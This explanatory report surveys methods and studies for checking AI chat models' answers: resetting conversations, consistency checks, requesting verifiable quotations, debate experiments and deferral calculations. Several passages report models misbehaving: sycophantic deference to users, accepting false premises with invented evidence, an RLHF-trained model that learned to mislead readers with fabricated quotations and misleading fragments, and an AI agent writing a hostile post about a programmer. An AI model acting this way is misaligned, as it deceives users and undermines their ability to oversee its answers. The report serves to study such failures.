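| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Says "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
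| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |

The bare objection cut accuracy to 30%. Stating the right answer worked well, but a user who already knew the answer would not need the check. Tran found that in other models, too, stating an answer changed the model's answer far more reliably than asking repeatedly.

Asking a model *Are you sure?* is a poor substitute for starting a new conversation. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after that question, and accuracy fell by 17%. However, *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that a challenge with no new information can help a model correct itself if it has room to reason before replying.

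Recent models still defer to users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in multi-turn conversations and found that they often told users what they wanted to hear. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced this in all eight, but made the replies of most of them more paternalistic.

Starting a new conversation does not help if the user carries the mistake into it. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), when a user wrote "I think the answer is X", models followed the suggestion on 12% to 52% of questions they could otherwise answer. When the user wrote it after the model had answered, they followed it on 61% to 100%. Gemma 3 showed the opposite pattern when the advice came from another model. It switched 85% of the time when its own answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. It is therefore unclear whether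 a new conversation makes a model more or less resistant to suggestion, but the user does better to leave the suggestion out either way.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that a wrong suggestion lowered performance by 34% on average when it came with reasoning written by another model, and by 11% and 7% when it was presented in two other ways. A participant who pasted the model's old explanation into a new chat would have lost much of the benefit of resetting.

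### When the model is wrong every time

The illustration assumed that the model's errors were scattered. If the model has instead learned something false, it might accept one particular wrong option 80% of the time and each of the others, including the right one, 20% of the time. Exactly one "True" would still appear on 49% of such questions, and the user would see the same clean pattern as before, but the option marked "True" would be right in only 5% of those cases.

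If one question in five is of this kind and the rest are like the first illustration, a single "True" is right 68% of the time instead of 84%. Asking about each option many times and taking the majority answer would remove nearly all the scattered errors. Almost every question would then produce exactly one "True", but one in five of those would be wrong.

Such errors are common in small models. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five prompt styles on 77 of 200 medical exam questions, so rewording the prompt would have made those answers look more trustworthy.

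To test whether a reset helps with such errors, Tran took 81 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly twice and asked each again in a new chat. None of the answers became correct, partly because Tran had set the model to always give its most probable answer, so the same question would normally get the same reply. Telling the model it could abstain if unsure was a little more informative. It abstained on 94% of the questions it kept getting wrong, but also on 62% of those it kept getting right.

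### The question about leadership

The check failed in the 2022 conversation about Kurt Lewin's leadership experiment. The participant tested only two of the four options, each in a new conversation. The model correctly rejected laissez-faire leadership as the style that had produced the most work, then wrongly rejected authoritarian leadership. The participant chose "democratic" without testing it or the remaining option, a mix of laissez-faire and democratic.

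Two rejections are weak grounds for choosing a third option. With the 80% and 20% from the first illustration, each untested option has a 40% chance of being right and each rejected one has a 10% chance. The participant did have another reason for the choice, since the model's first verdict had included an unrequested claim that the democratic group was the most productive. Given that claim, testing the remaining options might not have helped. The model could easily have answered "True" for "democratic" and "False" for the mixed option, leaving a single, wrong "True".

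The explanations were a better warning because they contradicted each other. In the first, democratic leadership ranked highest, authoritarian leadership came in the middle, and laissez-faire leadership produced the least work. In the second, authoritarian leadership was the least effective, and "participative" leadership ranked above both authoritarian and democratic, which counted against the option the participant chose.

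The two rankings could not both be true, so at least one verdict came with a false account of the experiment. The participant could have asked the model to rank all the styles by output in a new conversation, or reported low confidence. Without the explanations, the participant would not have seen the problem, because two verdicts of "false" do not conflict. Short answers expose the user to less invented context but leave less to compare.

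### Automated versions of the check

Programs can run similar checks on a much larger scale. In the best-known method, self-consistency, a program asks a model the same question many times and takes the most common answer. For Ding's audit, 53 people on a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, asking each question 50 times. On four-option science questions, in 77% of cases at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

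A smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, reached that level of agreement less often (62% of cases) and was wrong less often when it did (36%). The larger model was more consistent but not more accurate. In a separate comparison, asking the smaller model to reason first lowered its error rate at high agreement from 39% to 28%. Ding found that higher agreement was weakly associated with correctness in every comparison.

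Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, studied why a model's repeated tries agree on a wrong answer. They simulated independent tries in which the model kept its usual preferences among the wrong options for each question. On the science questions, this reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement that GPT-4.1 showed when its majority answer was wrong. If a model prefers one wrong option strongly enough, its repeated tries will agree on that option without influencing one another, much as in the illustration of a learned falsehood.

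A method closer to the participants' is to ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of "True" as a score. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this method on four models, along with one that measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. They separated errors that varied between tries from errors that the model repeated in all 15 tries. The table shows how often each method would score a right answer above a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

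| Method | Errors that varied (%) | Errors repeated every time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing repeated answers | 82–92 | 36–54 |
| Asking whether the answer is true | 67–85 | 53–75 |

Asking whether each option was true caught some of the errors that repeating the question missed, but not reliably. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repetitions, but about as many that stayed the same. As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may be ones that consistency checks cannot find.

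Asking another model is more likely to expose such a mistake than resetting the same one again. In Tan's test, a large Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where one Qwen model had repeated it every time. But different models' errors are not independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. That is a looser test than Tan's, which required the second model to make the error consistently.

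Asking again may be more useful when a model rejects an answer than when it accepts one. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models judged each answer five times, and on average 92% of the verdicts on an answer matched the most common one. Rejections varied more than acceptances. The error that mattered in the leadership conversation was a rejection.

Consistent answers are still somewhat more likely to be right. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared repeated runs of AI agents, which take a series of actions to complete a task. Agents that took nearly the same steps each time were right on 82% to 87% of tasks, while those whose steps varied a lot were right on 41% to 65%. Much of that difference came from easy tasks, and on the hardest ones, 85% of the consistent results were wrong. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 60% of wrong answers to financial questions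 passed a common threshold for consistency, and most of those were identical under every rewording.

If replies contradict each other, at least one of them must be false. Agreement between replies is only weak evidence that they are true, and it is weakest on hard questions, where people most need a check.

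## Asking for quotations and finding them in the text

Users who have the document they are asking about can check a model's answer against it instead of against more answers from the same model. The QuALITY participants had the whole story or article on screen, but only five minutes to work. One of them told Bowman and colleagues that the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then add, "Please provide a quote from the passage that contains the answer."

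### The procedure

1. Ask the question, and ask for the exact words in the text that answer it.
2. Search the text for part of the quotation.
3. Decide whether the quotation answers the question.
4. Read the sentences before and after it.

Searching for five or six unusual words from the middle of a quotation usually works better than searching for the whole quotation. A line break or a different style of quotation mark can make a search for a long passage fail even though the model copied every word correctly. If the first search finds nothing, searching for other words from the quotation helps to show whether the model changed a word or made up the passage.

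The method works because the model finds the passage, and checking it takes the user far less time than finding it would. At the reading speed Bowman and colleagues assumed, about 170 to 330 words a minute, a participant could read at most a third of the text before time ran out. Reading a 50-word quotation with 100 words on either side takes 45 to 90 seconds, and searching for it takes a few seconds more. If the model picks a bad passage, the user loses a minute or so but does not have to believe anything false.

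Participants could often check a paraphrase too, by searching for a specific term it mentioned, such as "radium gun" or "Jupiter", and reading the scene. Rare terms work best, because a common one, such as the hero's name, appears on nearly every page. A failed keyword search is weaker evidence that the model invented something than a failed search for a quotation, because the model may have used a synonym. For example, a search for "girlfriend" finds nothing in a story that uses only "fiancée".

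### Existence, relevance and context

A search shows whether a quotation appears in the text. The user still has to judge whether it bears on the question and whether the surrounding text changes its meaning. For example, "I killed him" could be a confession or part of a dream, depending on the sentences around it.

A real quotation can fit more than one answer, which makes its relevance hard to judge. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a story about people trapped on an alien ship. The question asks for the ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver the passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. One writer argued for each answer, and both quoted the same line, in which the ship worries that its masters will be displeased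 if the passengers arrive damaged. The line is real and relevant, but it doesn't identify the masters. Elsewhere the ship explains that they only want to question and examine the passengers, and the story never mentions bounty hunters. A user should therefore compare a quotation with every possible answer, including those the model hasn't proposed.

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models reliably identified relevant documents but scored much lower on identifying the exact words that supported their answers. Adding the citations after writing the answer raised one model's score for finding the right passage from 6 to 24 out of 100, but lowered another's from 29 to 21. The participant who recommended asking for quotations thought the request might also make the model's answers more faithful to the text. The mixed scores suggest that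 any such effect depends on the model and on when it looks for evidence.

### The "Soul Eaters" conversation

Bowman and colleagues published two randomly chosen QuALITY conversations. In one of them, a participant gets a poor quotation and still finds the right answer. The story is *The Soul Eaters*, about a space patrol captain named Dennis. The question is what, apart from the expense, was the downside of his night in a place called the Jovian Chamber. In options B and C, he misses a call to help capture a space pirate. In B a Martian also mugs him, while in C his employer disciplines him and he loses his girlfriend. Option A is about an overpriced room, and option D is about addictive hypnotic drugs that put him in rehab.

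The participant asked for the downside and for the excerpt that gave the answer. The model replied that the night had distracted Dennis from his duties and let a pirate named Koerber escape. The excerpt it offered as proof describes Dennis rereading a letter from a woman named Marla while a dancer performs in a pleasure palace. The excerpt does not mention the chamber, the pirate or a missed call. It refers to the wreck of Dennis's heart and to his career, which fits option C, but a reader would hardly notice this without already knowing the answer.

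The participant did not ask for a better excerpt. Five more questions followed, all in the same conversation:

- Asked about the consequences of Koerber's escape, the model said that Dennis was grounded from patrol duty.
- Asked whether anyone ever mugs Dennis, it began with "Yes" and then described his revenge on Koerber, with no mugging in it.
- Asked about a girlfriend, it said that Marla had broken off their engagement.
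- Asked about the hypnotics in the chamber, it called them powerful and highly addictive.
- Asked whether Dennis went into rehab, it said no.

The participant chose option C, which was correct. A user who noted only the first word of each reply would have had a reason to choose B, because the reply about the mugging began with "Yes".

The model gave no quotation for any of these five replies, and the transcript does not record whether the participant searched the story for any. Searching for the distinctive term "Jovian Chamber" would probably have led to the relevant scene faster than the model did. The mugging is harder to check because no quotation can prove that something never happens. If searches for "mugged", "robbed" and "stole" all fail, the event is unlikely but not ruled out.

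In the other published conversation, the participant used quotations from an article about American presidents' inaugural addresses to answer whether presidents give the public more or fewer directives over time. The participant asked for four quotations, including one about an early president and one about a recent address. The excerpts about Woodrow Wilson and Lincoln contained no directives. The last excerpt described a shift from explaining the government's policy to inspiring the public's behaviour, which comes close to stating the correct answer, that directives increased.

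### Questions that presuppose something

Participants found it useful to include facts they had already confirmed in their next question. One recommended "Tell me why Maitland was not at the party" over "Was Maitland at the party?" If the user has found the line that places Maitland elsewhere, the first wording saves a turn and directs the model to the missing detail. But if Maitland was at the party, it may lead the model to make up a reason for his absence.

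The question about hypnotics in the Jovian Chamber carried this risk because its premise came from option D, which was wrong. The model's reply that the drugs were highly addictive made that option look more plausible. The model still referred to Dennis's addiction even when it denied that he went into rehab. The participant avoided being misled by asking about rehab as an open question.

Newer models that reason before they answer still accept many false premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into questions with five levels of insistence. The mildest asked neutrally whether the claim was true, stronger ones assumed it was, and the strongest demanded an article with evidence for it. With reasoning on, models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5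 Pro failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims on average across the five levels, and 37% to 70% at the most insistent level. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2% to 11%, but it also made the models less likely to give a neutral answer, so their mistakes sounded more definite.

The researchers also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model selected favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. About 12% involved invented evidence, almost always when the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. In 57%, the model expressed doubt in its reasoning before it agreed, so users who can see the reasoning may find a warning there that is missing from the answer.

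These models answered from memory, and a model given the story's text may catch more false premises. But the user can avoid the problem by finding the premise in the text before putting it in a question. Until then, it is safer to ask a neutral question and request a quotation.

### What debates show about quotations

Studies of debate also provide evidence about quotations. In a debate, two advocates argue for opposite answers before a judge. Researchers have tested debate on QuALITY questions with two options, and some have compared it with consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge does not know whether that answer is right.

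Parrish and colleagues found no benefit from short debates. They hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about a story and to support their arguments with excerpts from it. Sixteen judges had five minutes for each judgment and limited access to the story. They got 74.8% right with only the excerpts, 72.8% with the arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading each side's reply to the other. None of these differences in accuracy was statistically significant. When the payments encouraged judges to abstain if unsure, they were wrong about 13% to 14% of the time with or without the arguments.

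Everyone in that experiment saw the excerpts, because an earlier study by members of the same team had found that excerpts raised accuracy. Judges who had a few minutes and the relevant passages apparently gained nothing measurable from someone else's argument for an answer.

Two later studies kept the story from the judges entirely and found that debate beat consultancy. In Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, most of the advocates were university students with competitive debating experience. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the advocates were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The table gives the percentage of questions that human judges answered correctly.

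| Study | Advocates | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78 | 88 |

Both teams made sure judges could tell real quotations from invented ones. Michael and colleagues' software highlighted verbatim quotations in yellow and listed them in a side panel in the order they appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues' software checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it as verified or unverified. Khan and colleagues instructed judges to trust only the verified quotations. They point out that without such a system, an advocate for the wrong answer could invent another version of the story.

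After one of the practice rounds, 16 of Khan's 21 judges answered a survey, and 81% of them said they mostly relied on quotes when deciding. In Michael's debates between people, judges were right 84% of the time, although the quotations revealed an average of only 3.5% of the story, or fewer than 200 words.

These results are compatible with Parrish's because the studies asked different questions. Her team asked whether arguments help a judge who already has excerpts and some access to the text, while the later teams asked whether two advocates are better than one when the judge has no text. Khan and colleagues tested something closer to Parrish's question, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. It was most accurate when given only verified quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with only arguments. Any added prose helped the advocate for the wrong answer. It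 is uncertain whether human judges would show the same order, since the model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

Every quotation a judge checks can be genuine while the decisive passage stays hidden. In 52% of the consultancies that Michael's judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of an advocate who was defending the wrong answer. In Khan's study this figure was 74%. In debates the opponent could supply the missing passage, and the most common cause of error in debates in both studies was that the advocate for the right answer had failed to do so. Michael's comparison with GPT-4 is consistent with this. GPT-4, which gained nothing from having an opponent, quoted about a third as much as the human debaters in each round, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

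A user who asks a chat model for a supporting quotation is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy, because a single source chooses all the evidence. As in a debate, the user can get evidence for each option by asking, in separate conversations, for the passage that best supports it. If there are no options, the user can ask for the strongest passage against the model's answer. The user can also open the text and read around a quotation, which these judges could not do. Some questions will still be difficult. In about a quarter of the debates that Khan's judges got wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations.

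### Invented quotations

Professional writers have published invented quotations that a search of the source would have caught. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica ran an article about Scott Shambaugh, a programmer who had blogged about an AI agent that wrote a hostile post about him. The article attributed sentences to his blog that were not there. Techdirt reprints his comment that the quotations "were not written by me, never existed".

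Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* includes the reporter's own account. He was ill and in a hurry when he tried an AI tool meant to extract exact passages from the blog post. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he put into the article as quotations without checking them against the original. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) retracted the article and called the fabricated quotations a serious failure of the site's standards. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that he later lost his job.

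The blog post was a couple of pages long, so searching it for one of the sentences would have taken seconds. The case also shows that when a user pastes in a text, what the model writes about it isn't always quotation. By the reporter's account, he had asked ChatGPT about the refusal, and he may never have asked for exact words.

Most current models copy accurately when they are given the text and asked for quotations. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections of four medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program looked for each quotation in the section the model cited, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle. Eleven models attached at least one genuine quotation to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models. Claude Haiku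 4.5 attached a genuine quotation to only 56.5% of its claims, because it left out many citations and 31% of the quotations it gave failed the match.

Models are much less reliable when they have to produce sources from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search. Among the five released in 2026, 35.3% of responses contained a reference to a paper that did not exist, and only 31.8% were correct in every detail. The study did not test quotations, but a quotation attributed to a nonexistent paper can't be accurate. Users who want a quotation are better off pasting in or attaching the document, even if the model seems able to answer without it.

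### Real quotations that prove too little

When Zhang, Chen and colleagues supplied the text, the more common problem was that a genuine quotation supported only part of the claim. For example, a model might write that adults in a certain age group should take a drug, but quote a sentence that recommends the drug without mentioning age. The researchers used another language model, whose judgments they had checked against people's, to decide whether the quotations supported every part of a claim. The table gives percentages of all the claims each model made. For the last column, the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations.

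| Model | Genuine quotation | Supports at least part of the claim | Supports all of it | Supports all of it after a further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Nearly everything Claude Opus 5 wrote came with a quotation that a user could find in the text, but the quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims. Better quotations raised that share to 85.1%, so most of the claims that had lacked full support were not invented. When a quotation covers only half of a claim, the user can ask for another that covers the rest, and treat that part as unconfirmed until the model provides one. GPT-5 mini did slightly better than GPT-5.4 at supporting its claims with quotations,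 so the largest models were not always the best.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied training that rewards a model for winning people's approval, which could encourage it to mislead them in a way the medical guidelines did not. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically involves building an automatic scorer that imitates human ratings, then training the model to score highly. The researchers used it to train Llama 2, a small model from Meta, to choose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argue for its choice. They built one scorer from judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected and another from the preferences of chatbot users.

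They then gave 35 experienced readers the question, the text and the model's argument, and three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training the model with the first scorer raised the readers' error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Training it with the second raised the error rate from 40.8% to 48.2%. The model had become hardly any more accurate, but the share of its wrong answers that readers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first scorer and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The readers used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they had not simply become careless.

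The evidence the model offered is part of the explanation. The model invented evidence before the training too, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to its answer, and after the training its inventions were more convincing. In one argument about the finances of academic journals, the trained model presented made-up statistics as quotations, and a reader commented that they showed the answer was correct. In other arguments it picked real fragments of the text that seemed to support the wrong answer, and even readers who tried to check these against the passage had trouble.

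Llama 2 is long out of date, and the error rates are a poor guide to current models. But the readers had the text in front of them, just as the 2022 participants did. Searching it for one of the made-up statistics would have exposed the invention within seconds. To catch a misleading fragment, they would have had to read the surrounding text or look for a passage that contradicted it, and they had only three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

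## Whether the questioning produced the gain

On MMLU, the 2022 participants scored 18 points higher with the model than either they or the model scored alone. It is unusual for the combination to beat both. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools experiments on people working with AI systems and finds that the combination usually beats people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI system alone, the combination scored on average about a third of a standard deviation below the people or the AI system, whichever did better alone.

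If questioning the model produced the gain, other people could learn the same methods and use them on harder questions. Recchia and colleagues propose another explanation, in which the questioning may have contributed little.

### The deferral rule

Participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and the model's answer when they didn't. This requires no skill at questioning the model. It works whenever the person and the model know different things and the person can tell which answers they know.

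A rough calculation, which neither research team published, illustrates how much the rule could explain. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. If they know a share k of the answers, they score k + (1 − k)/4 alone, so the participants' unaided score of 57.2% implies that they knew 42.9% of the answers. Suppose they take the model's answer on the remaining questions, where it is right 57.2% of the time. That adds almost 33 points, for a total of 75.6%, compared with the participants' actual score of 75.4%.

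The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, which is 4.8 points below the observed 76.8%. So the rule could account for the whole gain on MMLU and most of the gain on QuALITY.

The close match on MMLU is partly luck, because the result depends on the assumptions. Each of the middle three rows in this table changes one assumption from the first row (all figures are percentages).

| Assumption | MMLU | QuALITY |
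|---|---|---|
| People know the answer or guess among four options | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| People can always rule out one wrong option | 72.5 | 68.5 |
| The model is right on 70% of the questions people know | 70.1 | 68.6 |
| The model does as well as with the best automatic prompting | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Observed score | 75.4 | 76.8 |

If people can rule out an option, more of their unaided score comes from good guesses and less from answers they know. The third row allows for some questions being easy for both people and the model, so the model is less accurate on the questions where people need it. The fourth row is probably too generous, since the best automatic prompting used 20 attempts per question. But participants asked the model for its reasoning, so they may have got better answers than the model gave when asked directly.

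The rule also assumes that people can tell which answers they know. That is plausible for MMLU, where the participants' unaided confidence was close to their accuracy. On QuALITY they were underconfident, so they might have taken the model's answer to some questions they would have got right themselves. They also didn't know the QuALITY stories beforehand, so whether they knew an answer depended on what they had read, and time spent talking to the model left less time to read.

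Finally, the calculation treats three sets of questions as comparable: those participants answered with assistance, those they answered unaided, and the larger set on which Bowman and colleagues tested the model alone. The participants' sets had only 100 questions each, so the 4.8-point gap on QuALITY could be due to chance.

The rule adds less as models improve. If the model answers a share m of the questions correctly, the rule adds k(1 − m) to the model's score. That comes to 18 points for the 2022 model on MMLU, but only 4 points for a model that gets 90% right, even if people know just as much as before.

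### How well people defer in practice

The calculation assumes that people can get the model's best answer whenever they want it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) provides data for checking this. In the study, 650 online workers answered MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment. They answered some questions alone and others with a model, which they could question however they liked. The table applies the same calculation to the GPT-4o results. The ranges in the last column cover two groups, one that tried each question alone first and one that went straight to the model.

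| Subject | Users alone (%) | Model alone (%) | Deferral rule (%) | Users with the model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 78 | 99 | 100 | 90–92 |
| High school mathematics | 41 | 85 | 88 | 70–73 |
| College mathematics | 28 | 73 | 74 | 52 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 90 | 78–79 |

Users scored well below what the rule predicts in every subject. The moral scenarios are the closest parallel to the 2022 result, since people working alone scored about the same as the model alone. The rule predicts a gain of about 17 points there, but users gained 5 or 6. Users came closer to the predicted score with Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model. In physics they scored 67% to 73%, and the rule predicts 73%.

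The users' wording explains much of the shortfall. In more than 300 conversations, a user ended with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 tries on its own. GPT-4o gave the right answer in 36% of those conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out information or asked a related but different question. Chang and colleagues had disabled copying and pasting, so users had to put each question into their own words.

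Deferring well may take some skill at questioning. The 2022 participants matched the rule's prediction on MMLU, but these users mostly did not. The 2022 participants may have needed careful questions just to get the answers that the rule assumes the model will give.

Questioning sometimes drew out correct answers that GPT-4o rarely gave on its own. Chang and colleagues also looked at questions that GPT-4o, working alone, got right in fewer than 10% of its tries. When users answered these questions correctly, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in about half of those cases.

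People who know the subject seem to do better. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (Sheffer, Miron and colleagues, 2025), medical students answered 50 questions on children's medicine and rated their confidence. They then chose which questions to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, and answered all 50 again. Before the discussions, the students were right on about 53% of the questions they chose to discuss, and the better partner in each pair (nearly always the model) was right on 76.8%. Afterwards, the students were right on about 81%, which was higher than the better partner's initial score.

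When the better partner's confidence was low, it was right on 24.5% of questions, while the other partner was right on 67.0%. The researchers also calculated that ideal deferral, meaning switching to the other partner's answer in those cases, would have added 8.0 points to the better partner's score, compared with the 5.9 points the discussions added.

That comparison makes the deferral explanation more plausible but doesn't establish it. Partners who both start with wrong answers can sometimes work out the right one together. The ideal figure also uses hindsight about which partner was right more often at each level of confidence. The model's confidence was measured by asking it the same question ten times, and the students never saw those repeated answers. In one published conversation, a student gave up the right answer for the model's wrong one and became more confident.

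### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of deferral in the 2022 data and in data from a replication. If participants mostly kept answers they already knew or accepted the model's first reply, correct answers should have tended to come from shorter conversations, and on MMLU they did. The table gives the average number of messages participants sent per question.

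| Data | Before a right answer | Before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

In both sets of MMLU data, participants who had reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. On QuALITY, neither difference in the number of messages was statistically significant.

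None of this shows that questioning did any harm. A hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. Suppose half the questions are easy, and participants send three messages about each and get 90% right. On the hard half, they send seven messages about each and get 60% right, where a single message would have got them only 50%. Right answers would then follow 4.6 messages on average and wrong answers 6.2, even though the extra messages had raised accuracy on the hard half by ten percentage points.

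Sheffer and colleagues found that people do save their questions for hard problems. Before any discussion, the whole group had answered correctly 64.9% of the time on problems that students chose to discuss with the model, compared with 78.0% on problems for which students did not consult it.

Participants sent nearly five messages per question on MMLU, so they did not follow the simplest form of the deferral rule, which never takes more than one. They clearly questioned the model, but the data can't show whether the later messages improved their answers or only made them more confident.

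The evidence that questioning helped is somewhat stronger on QuALITY, where the deferral calculation doesn't explain the full gain and participants could check the model's answers. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) tested a similar task, in which people answered questions about a document with an assistant that looks up passages. They did better than the assistant alone with every model tested, and one of their methods was to split a question into parts and ask about each separately. But they also used the document itself for about a third of the questions, so questioning the assistant cannot account for all of the improvement.

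### An experiment with unfamiliar questions

To reduce the influence of people's own knowledge, Recchia and colleagues tested them on topics that few participants would know. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two options: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine, and one on which of two sentences was grammatical in Lojban, an invented language. The model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now long out of date. The researchers had asked it every question beforehand and selected them so that each participant would get three it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly.

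Participants first gave the probability that each option was right. They then questioned the model for as long as they liked, without using the web, and gave their probabilities again. They spent about seven minutes on each question. Comparing the two sets of probabilities shows how the conversation changed each person's estimates, which the 2022 experiment could not show.

All participants first read a tutorial on the 2022 methods, including resets and separate true-false checks. It also warned that long explanations can mislead, and suggested resetting, then asking about individual facts from an explanation to see whether the model gave the same answers.

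Participants' accuracy rose from 55% before the conversations to 71% after them. But the model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by copying them. The difference is statistically significant.

The deferral rule would not have helped much here. With two options, an unaided score of 55% implies that people knew only 10% of the answers, and the rule would have raised their score to 77.5%. Participants were also poor judges of what they knew. When they said before the conversation that they were doing more than guessing, their answers were right 60% of the time. Keeping those answers instead of taking the model's would have lowered their scores.

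Recchia and colleagues think participants rarely used the rule or used it badly. Short conversations were associated with higher accuracy on MMLU, but not in this experiment.

The experiment shows that people who have learned the 2022 methods can still do worse than the model alone. It does not show that the methods are useless, because every participant learned them and there was no untrained group for comparison.

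Other differences may have contributed to the result. These participants had only four questions and, as far as the published procedure shows, did not see the correct answers, which the 2022 participants had seen. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reports tentative evidence that people and AI systems work together better when people learn how their answers turned out.

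### When the model was wrong

Participants became more confident in the model's answers even when they were wrong, but the increase was larger when they were right. Someone who started at 50% confidence in the model's answer would, on average, have moved to about 82% when it was right and about 69% when it was wrong.

The model's first answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. Since they were right on 71% of all the questions, they must have got about 473 of the other 576 right, or 82%. By this rough count from the published figures, they gained 72 right answers and lost about 103 compared with copying the model's first answer every time.

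Some of the lost answers may not have been the participants' fault. The model could give a different answer in conversation from the one it had given beforehand. Participants also got credit only if they gave the right answer a probability above 50%, so someone who stayed at exactly 50% got none.

The researchers read all 72 conversations in which participants did better than the model. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from several questions to reach the right answer, or did both. In another 20, the model simply argued for the right answer this time. The remaining 12 included people who learned nothing useful, people who apparently chose the opposite of what they meant, one who already knew the answer, and one who broke the rules by looking elsewhere.

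Those 40 conversations are good evidence that questioning can expose a model's mistake, but they do not show that it helped on balance, because the researchers read only conversations that ended well. Some of the 103 losses may have happened because a participant found a contradiction and abandoned a first answer that was right. Reading the losses too would show how reliably a contradiction signaled a mistake.

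### Arguments for both answers

Before they began questioning, half the participants also read two model-written arguments, one for each option. These were meant to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the model to be right may accept its answer too readily, and an argument for the other option gives them a reason to hesitate.

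Participants who read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate when it was wrong. They scored 73% overall, against 69% for the others, but their accuracy did not improve significantly more than the others' did. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a 20-point improvement on those would have raised the overall score by 5 points. The result for wrong answers came from an analysis the researchers had not planned, so it needs repeating.

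The arguments made participants' stated probabilities less accurate. Their Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between stated probabilities and the truth, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues explain that participants who hadn't read the arguments were more confident in the model, which was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same confidence would have worsened their scores.

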